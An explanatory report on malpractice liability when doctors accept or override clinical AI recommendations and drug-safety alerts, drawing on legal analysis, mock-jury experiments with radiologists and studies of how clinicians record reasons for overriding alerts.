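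In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues against an automatic duty to defer to AI under English law. Under that law, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did and that opinion has a logical basis. Berz argues that an AI's superior statistics cannot show on their own that a refusal to defer was unreasonable. An AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor treating a particular patient, and published accuracy figures rarely allow that comparison. High average accuracy can also hide worse results for minorities and people with rare conditions.

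The gap between test results and hospital performance supports some of this caution, because a doctor who knows only a system's test accuracy can't tell how far to trust its recommendations on the ward. Berz cites a Microsoft system that reached up to 85% accuracy on diagnostic case studies, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. Berz also cites research in which models of a kind widely used in hospitals missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries.

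Berz accepts that a duty to follow AI could arise. Regulators would have to approve the tool, and an authoritative body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence would have to endorse it. The tool would also have to suit the patient, and the doctor would need to be able to understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. Even then, a doctor who departed from the recommendation would not automatically be negligent, but would have to give a clinical reason. Berz thinks a doctor could justify not using such a tool at all with evidence that it is biased or unsuited to the patient, but not with mere unease.

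This makes written reasons more important. English courts already expect doctors to explain departures from an established protocol, and they may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep records it had a duty to keep. In one case, an employer had not carried out mandatory noise assessments, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favorably. In another, a missing call log did not count against the defendant because there was no duty to preserve it. Berz wants doctors to record how they accepted, modified or set aside an AI's output. Doctors would then have to write a record whether they followed the AI or overrode it, so in the simple model the effort of writing would not discourage overriding.

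The two accounts differ most when an AI is demonstrably accurate but no professional body has endorsed it. Froomkin and colleagues think a US doctor who overrides such an AI already takes a serious risk, while Berz thinks an English doctor keeps full discretion. Berz's account seems closer to how courts usually identify the standard of care, which is through experts and guidelines. But in US states where the standard is only what is reasonable, juries could reach Froomkin and colleagues' result before any professional body endorses the AI.

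They could do so only if the respectable-minority defense failed. Froomkin and colleagues think the defense would not generally protect doctors who refuse to adopt a demonstrably better technology. Price and colleagues' prediction about the order of legal change depends on the defense lasting longer. The profession doesn't yet seem to regard AI as standard. Medical Economics (2025) reported that 18 US and European surgeons in focus groups held by Gerke's team did not consider AI part of the current standard of care, but many expected it to become so.

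### What courts have decided so far

No published court decision up to late 2026 appears to have resolved a malpractice claim that depended on whether a doctor should have accepted or rejected an AI recommendation. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When Clinical AI Causes Patient Harm*, wrote in June that no appellate court had yet ruled on who pays when a doctor follows a wrong AI recommendation. Lauren DeMoss, a health care lawyer quoted in Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?*, says there is little case law but expects more. These sources, a technology company's blog and a physicians' website, are weak evidence that no such case exists, and settlements and jury verdicts often leave no published opinion.

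The nearest precedent is the Supreme Court of Alabama's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), the case in which two doctors relied on a heart-screening result that was wrongly reported as normal. Both were family physicians whose clinic licensed HeartWise's screening program, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The court sent the case back for further proceedings, so its ruling did not settle whether the doctors had been negligent.

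The court's treatment of the software developer may matter more for overrides. Mello and Guha explain that the court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer partly because the license gave physicians final responsibility for decisions. A contract that leaves doctors free to override can thus help the developer avoid liability and leave the doctors responsible for the result.

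Other software cases suggest that doctors may be easier to sue than developers. Mello and Guha found that patients struggle to win against developers unless they can identify a specific design defect, which is especially hard with an opaque AI model. Some patients do get further, as in *Lowe v. Cerner*, where a court upheld a claim that a confusing drug-management program had led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. Patients may also struggle to prove that a doctor should have distrusted an AI, because a model can work well for most people but fail for a particular group without the doctor knowing.

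Mello and Guha describe claims against doctors who relied on wrong software advice, not doctors who rejected correct advice. The closest equivalents to rejecting correct advice are cases involving ignored drug-safety alerts, where the software's log can become evidence at trial. Mello and Guha found that courts do not seem to distinguish AI from older software, so rulings about these much simpler alert systems could govern how doctors may respond to AI.

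## Radiologists who reject an AI finding and miss a diagnosis

The doctors in Tobia and colleagues' experiment chose between a standard dose and an unusual one. A radiologist who rejects an AI finding is instead disputing whether the scan shows a bleed or tumor at all. Price and colleagues observe that standard care is the safe legal choice, but this helps the radiologist little, because standard care means reporting what the scan shows, which is the point in dispute. If the AI was right, a jury will learn that the software flagged what the radiologist dismissed.

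### Mock verdicts on a missed bleed and a missed cancer

In 2025 Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and several colleagues published an experiment on such cases in the journal NEJM AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes it in detail. In the experiment, 652 people read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed, and 682 others read about a radiologist sued for missing a cancer. Each participant read one of five randomly assigned versions of the story, and the radiologist made the same mistake in all five. The table gives the share of participants who said the radiologist had not met the duty of care.

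| What participants read about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also found nothing | 50% | 63.5% |
| AI also found nothing, with a 1% false omission rate | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found the abnormality, with a 50% false discovery rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Compared with having no AI, a correct AI flag raised the share siding against the radiologist by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* quotes Bernstein, who calls this an "AI penalty" and was surprised by its size. When the AI also missed the abnormality, the share fell by only 6 points for the bleed and 2 for the cancer, which could easily be chance. These results suggest that using AI adds legal risk for radiologists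 who miss something it flagged, with little protection if the AI misses it too.

In the simple model of the choice, the penalty for wrongly overriding the AI's flag is about 30% higher in the bleed case and 20% higher in the cancer case than for the same mistake without AI. No version of the experiment had a radiologist accept a false flag, so it doesn't show the penalty for that mistake. That mistake can also harm patients, since a false report of a brain bleed could keep a stroke patient from getting a clot-dissolving drug.

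### What the error rates mean, and why they helped

The false discovery rate is the share of the AI's flags that are wrong. The false omission rate is the share of the scans it clears that do contain the abnormality. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) provides counts from which both rates can be calculated. The researchers ran 844 emergency head scans from a Danish hospital through a commercial bleed detector, and two senior neuroradiologists decided which scans contained a bleed.

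| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the scan | 55 | 203 | 258 |
| AI did not flag it | 8 | 578 | 586 |

The tool found 55 of the 63 bleeds. Of the 258 scans it flagged, 203 had no bleed, a false discovery rate of 79%. Of the 586 it did not flag, 8 had a bleed, a false omission rate of 1.4%. The false discovery rate was so high because only 7.5% of the scans contained a bleed. If half of them had, the same tool would have had a false discovery rate of about 23%.

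The Danish hospital was using an old version of the software. Antulov and colleagues cite a study in which a newer version detected 97.8% of bleeds and correctly cleared 99.5% of scans without one. With that accuracy, the false discovery rate among the Danish patients would have been only about 6%. A court would therefore need a rate for the version the radiologist used and for similar patients.

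Disclosing the error rates helped the radiologist most in the bleed case. When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false, the share siding against the radiologist fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, slightly below the share when no AI was used. In the cancer case, it fell by less than 6 percentage points. With roughly 136 people in each version, a difference that small could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that participants may have viewed the severity of the two conditions and their outcomes differently, but did not test this.

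Bernstein explains the softening by saying that people tend to think AI is "magic", and that reminding them of its mistakes makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. Another possibility is that participants used the AI's error rates to judge how careless the radiologist was. If half of all flags are false, rejecting one is not obviously careless. If the AI wrongly clears only 1% of scans, a bleed it missed was probably hard to see, so the radiologist's mistake looks more excusable.

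These explanations make different predictions when jurors hear that an AI is very accurate, with only 5% of its flags false. If any reminder that the AI makes mistakes helps the radiologist, this one should still help a little. If jurors treat the number as evidence, it should hurt the radiologist, who rejected a flag that was 95% likely to be right. The experiment tried only one value of each rate, so it can't show which explanation is correct. The answer matters in practice because a radiologist's lawyer would want the jury to hear that 79% of an AI's flags are false, but might not want it to hear that 6% are.

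Jurors could also read too much into a low false omission rate. Only 7.5% of the Danish patients had a bleed, so software that never flagged anything would have had a false omission rate of 7.5%. A rate of 1% is better, but it should be compared with that 7.5%.

Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall and a co-author of the experiment, told AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) that simple facts such as a false positive rate "can actually have a big influence" on juries. A hospital can supply its own rate only if it has compared the AI's flags with what patients turned out to have.

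### A first opinion formed without the AI

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues used the brain-bleed case again in a study published in Nature Health in March 2026. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the scenario. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor wants to give t-PA, a drug that can make a brain bleed worse, so the patient first has a CT scan to rule out a bleed. The AI flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient receives the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

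The 282 participants each read one of two versions, in which the error and the injury were identical. In the first, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the second, the radiologist read the scan without the AI and found no bleed, then read it again after the AI flagged it and reached the same conclusion. In the single-read version, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the double-read version. Given the sample size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 33 percentage points.

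The 52.9% is close to the 56.3% who sided against the radiologist in the earlier experiment when there was no AI, so the first read seems to have removed most or all of the AI penalty, although this compares two separate groups of participants. If a verdict against the radiologist costs 100 units and a false alarm costs 20, the radiologist in the simple model would need to be 79% sure that the flag was wrong before overriding it after a single read, but only 73% sure after a double read. This calculation ignores the fact that most injured patients never sue.

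Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, suggests that jurors may have seen the single read as passive deference to the AI. That doesn't fit the scenario well, because the radiologist had contradicted the AI. Jurors may have thought two looks were more careful than one, or given the radiologist credit for forming an opinion that the AI could not have influenced. The study can't separate these explanations, because the double read added a second look and also placed one look before the AI's flag. A third version, with both reads after the flag, would have helped. If jurors value the extra effort, a radiologist could get the same protection by looking again at any scan where they disagree with the AI, but if they value independence, the first read has to come before the AI's output.

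In a real lawsuit, the radiologist would also have to prove that the first read happened. A time-stamped note made before the AI's output appeared would prove this. It would also show that the radiologist examined the scan twice, the second time with the AI's warning in view, and reached the same answer. That would make it harder for the patient's lawyer to argue that the radiologist had barely looked at the scan.

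The same note could hurt a radiologist who defers to the AI. Suppose the first note records a bleed, the AI finds none, and the radiologist changes the report to match the AI. If there was a bleed, the record now proves that the radiologist found it and then removed it from the report. Neither study tested what happens when radiologists change their minds, and AJMC notes that nobody knows whether a double read reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality too. Recording a first opinion could therefore make radiologists more willing to stand by it, whether or not it is right.

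### The time a second read takes

In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein presents the choice as a trade-off between reading time and legal risk, and thinks each practice has to settle it for itself. The added reading time depends heavily on which scans the radiologist reads twice. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) reports that after a large US network of remote radiologists introduced a bleed detector, head scans that had no bleed and weren't flagged took an average of 8 minutes 38 seconds to read. Reading every such scan twice from scratch would roughly double that time.

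But a radiologist who has recorded a first opinion needs to look again only if the AI's result differs. In that network, the AI's result differed from the radiologist's report on 4,848 of 58,321 scans, or about one in 12. If each second look took as long as a full read, it would add an average of about 45 seconds per scan. The true average may be higher, because these radiologists could see the AI's output as they worked and might have disagreed with it more often if they hadn't seen it. This shorter routine would still produce the sequence that the mock jurors treated more leniently: a read without the AI, a flag, and another read.

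Carey reports that Virtual Radiologic, a US company whose radiologists read scans remotely, does not show them the AI's output until they have signed their reports, to avoid biasing them. Software then compares each report with the AI's result. If they differ, a second radiologist reviews the case and returns it to the first, who decides whether to amend the report. This leaves a clear record of the first radiologist's original opinion. It may also leave a record that a colleague sided with the AI, and a radiologist who still refused to amend the report might find that harder to explain than a disagreement with software.

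### The overrides that juries never see

Every participant in these experiments judged a radiologist who had been wrong. Real juries also rarely see correct overrides, because unharmed patients have no grounds to sue. In the teleradiology study, the AI flagged 5,656 scans, and radiologists overrode 79% of the flags, reporting no bleed on 4,464 scans. The study counted all of those overrides as correct because it treated the radiologist's report as the truth. If 1% of them, about 45, were mistakes and every one of those patients sued, juries would see those 45 cases and none of the roughly 4,400 correct overrides. Accepting every flag would have prevented the 45 lawsuits, but the radiologists would also have reported about 4,400 bleeds that did not exist.

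A false discovery rate can tell jurors about the missing cases, because it shows how often rejecting a flag is the right decision. That may be a better reason to disclose it than sympathy for the radiologist. To calculate the rate, a hospital has to know when its radiologists disagreed with the AI and who was right, but some radiologists would rather not leave that evidence. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reports that radiologists at a European congress in March worried that a recorded disagreement could be used against them. Hugh Harvey, a British radiologist, replied that trends matter more than single cases. If a whole department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI probably has a problem, but if only one radiologist does, the problem may be with the radiologist. Harvey estimated that radiologists see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of reports, many of them harmless. His argument about trends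 may not reassure a radiologist being sued over a single case.

Like Tobia and colleagues' experiment, these studies leave out much of a real trial. Participants in the Nature Health study answered online after reading a short story and a brief definition of the duty of care. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that participants in the earlier study were US adults aged 18 to 89 whose primary language was English. Neither group deliberated or heard expert witnesses. Expert testimony about whether a competent colleague would have seen the bleed could easily matter more to a jury than the AI's flag.

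The participants also judged only whether the radiologist had breached the duty of care, not whether the breach caused the injury. Neither study varied whether the radiologist had recorded a reason for rejecting the flag. The differences between versions of the story are therefore more informative than the percentages.

### Whether radiologists change what they do

Grayson Baird, a radiology researcher at Brown who worked on both jury studies, thinks radiologists have strong incentives to agree with AI. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, he said that if a radiologist disagrees with AI and is wrong, "this will be used against you," and that patients end up with unnecessary scans and tests as a result. This would be defensive medicine, in which doctors change their care to reduce their legal risk. The prediction is reasonable,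 but verdicts from mock jurors can't show that radiologists behave this way.

The closest study is an older experiment on radiologists themselves, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023). Radiologists read the same 90 chest x-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided which patients needed a follow-up CT scan. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the researchers supplied fake AI results, including 8 that wrongly called a healthy patient abnormal and 4 that wrongly called a cancer patient normal. They told the radiologists in one session that the AI's results would be deleted and in another that the results would be kept on file.

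| | Healthy patients wrongly sent for follow-up | Cancer patients wrongly not sent |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| Wrong AI result, to be deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| Wrong AI result, to be kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |

The radiologists followed false flags more often when they expected the AI's result to stay on file, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The difference for missed cancers was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues assume that agreeing with a recorded AI result felt legally safer.

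This evidence is weak because the analysis included only five radiologists, after the researchers excluded a sixth who had partly seen through the cover story. Five people reading eight x-rays made 40 decisions per session, so a difference of 5.5 percentage points is about two decisions. The radiologists also knew they were in a study and nobody could sue them, which may have made the effect smaller than it would be in a hospital. If the effect is real, the prospect of a record still mattered much less than the wrong AI result, which raised unnecessary follow-ups by 29 percentage points even when the radiologists expected that result to be deleted.

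AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study that helps explain the larger effect. When an AI wrongly cleared a mammogram, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell by 32 percentage points, and they looked less at the images. This looks like automation bias. Fear of lawsuits is an unlikely explanation, since a radiologist worried about being sued for a missed cancer would have reason to keep looking.

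Surveys show that fear of legal liability is common among radiologists. According to *Radiologist burnout*, more than 52% of breast imaging specialists who answered one survey named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, though the question was not about AI. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) asked 65 radiologists about an AI tool they used in their daily work to detect brain bleeds. Twenty-one (32%) agreed that they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it. One wrote that the AI "could potentially 'frame' me," and some worried about results that arrived after they had signed their reports.

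Yet only 2 of the 65 trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, so many of those who felt vulnerable were probably overriding it anyway. Fear may have affected their final reports less than it affected how long they spent on a scan or whom they consulted. Twenty said frequent false alerts made them second-guess their decisions, and a few comments mentioned extra consultations. In the teleradiology network, scans that the AI falsely flagged took about a minute longer to read than unflagged scans without a bleed. The extra minute could reflect legal caution or ordinary diligence, or the flagged scans may just have been harder to read.

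No study published by late 2026 appears to have measured whether fear of liability changes radiologists' reports, recalls or notes in practice. Breast screening would be a good place to look, because a radiologist who wants to be safe can recall the patient for more tests. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes researchers who found 7,365 false positives in the intermediate category of an AI that sorts mammograms by risk. They warned that recall rates would rise markedly if radiologists felt compelled to recall everyone in that category. A screening program could test whether fear of liability increases recalls by comparing recall rates before and after it began keeping the AI's scores in patients' records, as long as radiologists saw the same scores in both periods.

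## Drug-safety alerts that demand a reason before they can be dismissed

Researchers know little about how radiologists' decisions change when a disagreement with AI is recorded. But for more than twenty years, hospitals have asked doctors to explain why they override drug-safety alerts, which come from simpler software, and have kept millions of the answers.

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software checks the order against the patient's other drugs, recorded allergies and sometimes test results. If it finds a possible problem, it shows a warning, and the doctor can cancel the order, change it or override the warning. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes the system at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. It had about 5,000 rules about pairs of drugs and sorted its alerts into three levels. A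 life-threatening combination triggered a hard stop, an alert that blocks an action until someone else approves it or a set condition is met. In this case, the doctor had to stop one of the drugs before going on. For a combination likely to cause serious injury, the doctor could override the alert after choosing a reason from a menu. Alerts about milder problems appeared without interrupting the doctor.

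Most drug alerts follow fixed rules and don't learn from patient data. Pharmacologists already know that certain drugs interact, so a programmer can write the warning as a rule. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, note that hospitals can buy lists of interactions and that a US government incentive program required electronic records to check for them. The ten US health care organizations they studied generated 3.1 million interaction alerts in 2016. There seems to be no record of comparable size for professionals overriding machine-learning systems.

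These rules are much cruder than a modern AI model. Many check only which two drugs the patient would be taking, not whether the patient has already taken them together safely for years. Doctors should therefore override them more often than they would an accurate AI.

### How often doctors override alerts, and how often they are right

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. The ranges for the main types of alert were also wide.

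| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46%–95% | 63.4%–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3%–95.6% | 0%–95% |
| Dose | 82%–96.8% | 43.9%–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4%–97.1% | 27%–87.5% |
| Prescribing for older patients | 2.1%–87.1% | 14.3%–57% |

The reviewers generally checked the patient's chart against published guidelines. Reviewers on the same study usually agreed, so the wide ranges probably come from differences in the alerts and in each study's criteria. Two studies covered interaction alerts from the same three years, yet reviewers judged 12% of overrides appropriate in one and 68% in the other.

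Override rates also depend on what researchers count. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) describes three studies that measured acceptance in two ways. When researchers counted only clicks on the alert itself, doctors accepted 18%, 26% and 40% of alerts. When they also counted later changes to the prescription, acceptance rose to 47%, 41% and 66%, respectively. For example, a doctor may dismiss a warning about warfarin, a blood thinner, but lower the dose soon afterwards. The higher figures may, however, include changes that doctors would have made without an alert.

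Alert fatigue is a habit of overriding alerts, which people develop when too many alerts are irrelevant. Hussain and colleagues compare it to a problem in aviation, where investigators linked a 1997 crash to a low-altitude alarm that controllers had disabled because it so often went off for no reason.

Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined all 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that prescribers at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, received in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Fewer than one alert in ten concerned the exact drug listed as the patient's allergy, and in 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, so most of these overrides may have been sensible. But prescribers also overrode 98.5% of alerts when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening,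 such as anaphylaxis, which suggests that habit played a part.

A high share of appropriate overrides can hide this problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts warn of real danger, and a tired doctor overrides 20 of those along with all 950 irrelevant ones. About 98% of the overrides are appropriate, but the doctor has missed 40% of the dangers.

Alerts can still be worth having even when doctors override nine in ten, because doctors reconsider the prescription that triggered the tenth. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which reported that alerts improved prescribing.

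### What doctors wrote at six Veterans Affairs hospitals

The prescribing software in US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals classed drug interactions as "critical" or, if less serious, "significant". A doctor who overrode a critical alert had to type a reason, which the software sent to a pharmacist with the order. Doctors who overrode a significant alert usually had nowhere to enter one.

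Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, collected 291,890 overrides from six VA medical centers, mostly over the year to June 2004. They didn't count orders that doctors cancelled after an alert, so the study can't give an override rate, but it does show how doctors used the box for entering a reason.

Doctors entered no reason for 53% of the critical alerts they overrode. The software probably accepted a press of the space bar or the enter key as a reason. Two members of the research team rated each entry by whether it would help a pharmacist judge the risk to the patient. A useful entry had to show that the doctor knew about the interaction and had done something to reduce the danger. Only 43% of the reasons doctors wrote for overriding critical alerts met this test, so about 20% of all overridden critical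 alerts had a useful reason.

Prescribers most often wrote that the patient had already been taking the combination, that someone was monitoring the patient, or that they were aware of the interaction. A pharmacist can't tell from the last kind of entry whether the patient is safe, and would have to phone the doctor to find out. Grizzle and colleagues suspect that pharmacists let many such orders through for fear of "crying wolf" too often. *Doctors override automated alerts on potential drug interactions*, a US government summary, adds that some entries were sarcastic.

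Grizzle and colleagues report that 72% of the overrides concerned critical alerts, but this figure may be wrong. Doctors gave no reason for 53% of overrides of critical alerts and 96% of overrides of significant ones. If 72% of the overrides were critical, about 65% of all overrides would have had no reason, but the study reports 84%. The total would be 84% if 72% were significant, so the two categories may have been swapped. In that case, doctors had to give a reason for about 82,000 overrides, not 210,000. The percentages within each category would not change.

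Blank boxes don't prove that the overrides were careless. The researchers didn't look at medical records, and they thought it plausible that doctors were usually right to override the alerts. Some doctors may have left the box blank because they assumed the pharmacist could read the patient's chart, or because they saw the alert as a private reminder.

### Menus in place of an empty box

Grizzle and colleagues suggested that a menu of reasons might work better than free text. All ten organizations that Wright and colleagues studied had menus, which together offered 177 different reasons, with as few as 3 at one site and 100 at another. Seven sites offered reasons that had nothing to do with drug interactions, often because they used the same menu for every type of alert. Doctors chose such reasons, like "patient is NOT pregnant", nearly 85,000 times in response to interaction warnings. Wright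 and colleagues infer that some users pick an item at random, or the first one listed, to get past the screen.

Other choices could mislead a colleague. A doctor could select "defer to pharmacist", but the software didn't necessarily notify the pharmacist. The most common category, about 40% of recorded reasons, was that the doctor would monitor the patient or take precautions, but at nearly every site the doctor had to order the monitoring separately.

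The menu of override reasons at two hospitals in Riyadh produced even less information. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.4 million alerts from June 2015 to December 2017. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them. The software required doctors to choose from the menu, but one option was "no overridden reason selected", which they picked for 37.7% of overrides. For another 43.4% they chose "physician approved override", which records only that a physician overrode the alert. Doctors typed free text for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

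Yet two clinical pharmacists who checked 307 of the overrides against patient records judged 79% appropriate. Four-fifths of all the alerts warned of duplicate drugs, and a doctor could trigger several by combining tablets of different strengths to make up one dose of warfarin. The pharmacists approved only 16 of 37 overrides of alerts about newly recorded drug allergies. The sample was small and took similar numbers from most types of alert, so the 79% doesn't estimate how often doctors were right overall. But a hospital that relied on the recorded reasons could not have told the appropriate overrides from the inappropriate ones.

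The doctors in Birmingham also chose from a menu of reasons, most often "Interaction noted, will take precautions". In informal conversations, doctors there told Masud and colleagues that they often expected a false alarm and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default.

### Promises to monitor the patient

Slight and colleagues checked whether doctors did what they said they would when they recorded reasons for overriding alerts. The primary care practices in the study had spent years removing unhelpful alerts, and doctors there overrode 60% of the serious interaction warnings, well below the rates in Riyadh or Birmingham. The researchers identified the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and reviewed eight overrides from each.

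They judged 158 of the 496 overrides (32%) inappropriate. Many of these put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, a dangerous heart rhythm or serotonin syndrome (a potentially life-threatening drug reaction). Because the sample came from the doctors who overrode alerts most often, the figure for all doctors at these practices may well be lower.

Among the appropriate overrides, doctors promised in 121 cases to monitor the patient as the alert recommended, but the charts showed that they did so in only 43 (36%). They promised to adjust the dose in 35 cases and did so in 21. In 80 cases, the doctor chose "other" and left the explanation blank. The researchers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of these, so a blank answer did not always mean that the doctor had no reason for the override.

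Doctors made similar promises when they overrode a more recent alert for high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports that doctors overrode it 742 out of 1,243 times. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Any of these could be a good reason to wait, but a hospital would have to check the charts to know whether the doctors followed through.

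### Whether demanding a reason reduces overriding

In the ten-site study, doctors overrode 93% of alerts at the two organizations that required a reason for every override. At the eight where reasons were optional, they overrode 90% and gave a reason for 37% of those overrides. The organizations differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of the requirement, but it gives no sign of a large one. Hussain and colleagues compared alert designs across published studies and likewise found that requiring a reason did not appear to make doctors accept more alerts. Sending alerts to pharmacists, who could then advise the doctor, did seem to help, perhaps because pharmacists filtered out irrelevant warnings.

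The simple model of the choice can explain this, because doctors reduced the effort of writing a reason to a keystroke. Following an alert is often more work, because the doctor has already chosen a drug and must now find another. If the penalty for either mistake is 100 units, the keystroke takes 1 unit of effort and finding another drug takes 10, the doctor would override whenever the chance that the alert is wrong seems higher than 45.5%, rather than 50%. The doctor would therefore override some alerts that seem slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

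Doctors also had little reason to expect anyone to question a poor answer. Wright and colleagues note that other users often can't see override reasons. Trials have tested whether an audience changes this by requiring clinicians to write a justification that colleagues could see.

In a randomized trial published in 2010, Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues tested an alert designed to be much harder to override. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, describes it as a "nearly hard stop". The alert blocked orders combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients on warfarin. Doctors could override it only by certifying, through a deliberately inconvenient procedure, that the patient needed both drugs.

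The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to this alert or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. After 57.2% of nearly hard-stop alerts, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the usual-practice group.

The university's review board, which protects people in research, stopped the trial after about six months. Four patients had needed one of the blocked drugs immediately and received it late. According to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, the delays lasted up to three days. None of the four was harmed. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the new alert would so obviously work that withholding it from the comparison group would be unethical.

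The trial shows that a burden large enough to change behavior can also prevent correct overrides. Some patients do need both drugs, and about 300 a year were still receiving them at Penn's hospitals, so giving up the order wasn't always right, even though the trial counted it as the desired response. In the simple model, if either mistake does 100 units of harm, a procedure with a burden of 40 units raises the threshold for overriding to 70%, so a doctor who is 65% sure that the alert is wrong follows it anyway. Whether the alert was worth the four delays depends on how many serious bleeds it prevented, which the acceptance figures don't measure.

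### Why hospitals and vendors leave the alerts on

Hospitals could reduce alert fatigue by switching off the warnings that doctors nearly always override for good reason. Masud and colleagues estimate that 52% to 70% of the allergy alerts in Birmingham might be unnecessary, because the patients had apparently tolerated the drug before.

Fear of lawsuits discourages cuts to the number of alerts. In *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk* (2011), Greenberg and Ridgely warned that vendors may resist reducing alerts because of their own liability. A year later, they reported that vendors' lawyers were advising their clients that a missing warning could become the basis of a claim. A patient harmed by a drug interaction that the software failed to flag can point to a specific omission, but it would be much harder to show that a doctor overlooked a vital alert because of the hundreds of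 useless ones before it.

Vendors also use contracts to stop hospitals from changing the severity of alerts. If a hospital's technicians modify the software anyway, even trivially, the vendor may be able to argue that the hospital contributed to a patient's injury. A hospital that removes an alert to spare its doctors an everyday nuisance would therefore take on a legal risk. But vendors may be less safe than they suppose. Ridgely and Greenberg point out that a patient could argue that excessive warnings are a design defect because they make the important ones useless. They found it unclear which risk was greater.

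They preferred that professional societies endorse a shorter list of important drug interactions. Courts would probably come to treat such a list as part of the standard of care, so vendors and hospitals would face less legal risk for leaving out other interactions. All prescribing systems in the Netherlands already used a national database of interactions.

These fears rested on very few cases. Ridgely and Greenberg searched two national databases of US verdicts and settlements and found perhaps six to eight malpractice claims against physicians over drug interactions, while a general search for malpractice returned more than 10,000 results. They found no appellate decision about an ignored interaction alert. The closest rulings held that doctors who had failed to consider warnings in a printed drug reference had fallen below the standard of care. Ridgely and Greenberg expected a doctor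 to fare even worse if the warning had appeared on the screen.

### An unexplained override at trial

Relias Media's *Did EP Override Safety Prompt for No Apparent Reason?* gives two lawyers' accounts of how such a record affects emergency physicians. The patient's lawyer may argue that the hospital's safety prompts set the standard of care, so a doctor who overrode one broke the hospital's rules. The defense replies that prompts are only guidelines and don't set the standard.

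An override is much harder to defend if the doctor wrote nothing down. Suppose a doctor decides that a patient's chest pain comes from a strained muscle and overrides a prompt to call the heart team. If it was a heart attack, the doctor may have to explain that decision years later. Joan Cerniglia-Lowensen, a lawyer, warns that testimony without a supporting note can look self-serving. Kenneth Rashbaum, also a lawyer, advises doctors whose software has no box for a reason to put it in their progress notes.

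A careless reason for overriding an alert could hurt a doctor in court more than no reason at all. If a doctor clicked "will monitor as recommended" and never ordered the test, the log would show that the doctor knew about the danger and what to do about it, but didn't do it. By Slight and colleagues' figures, this would apply to 78 of the 121 promises they checked. A jury could see a broken commitment even if the doctor had chosen that reason only to clear the screen quickly.

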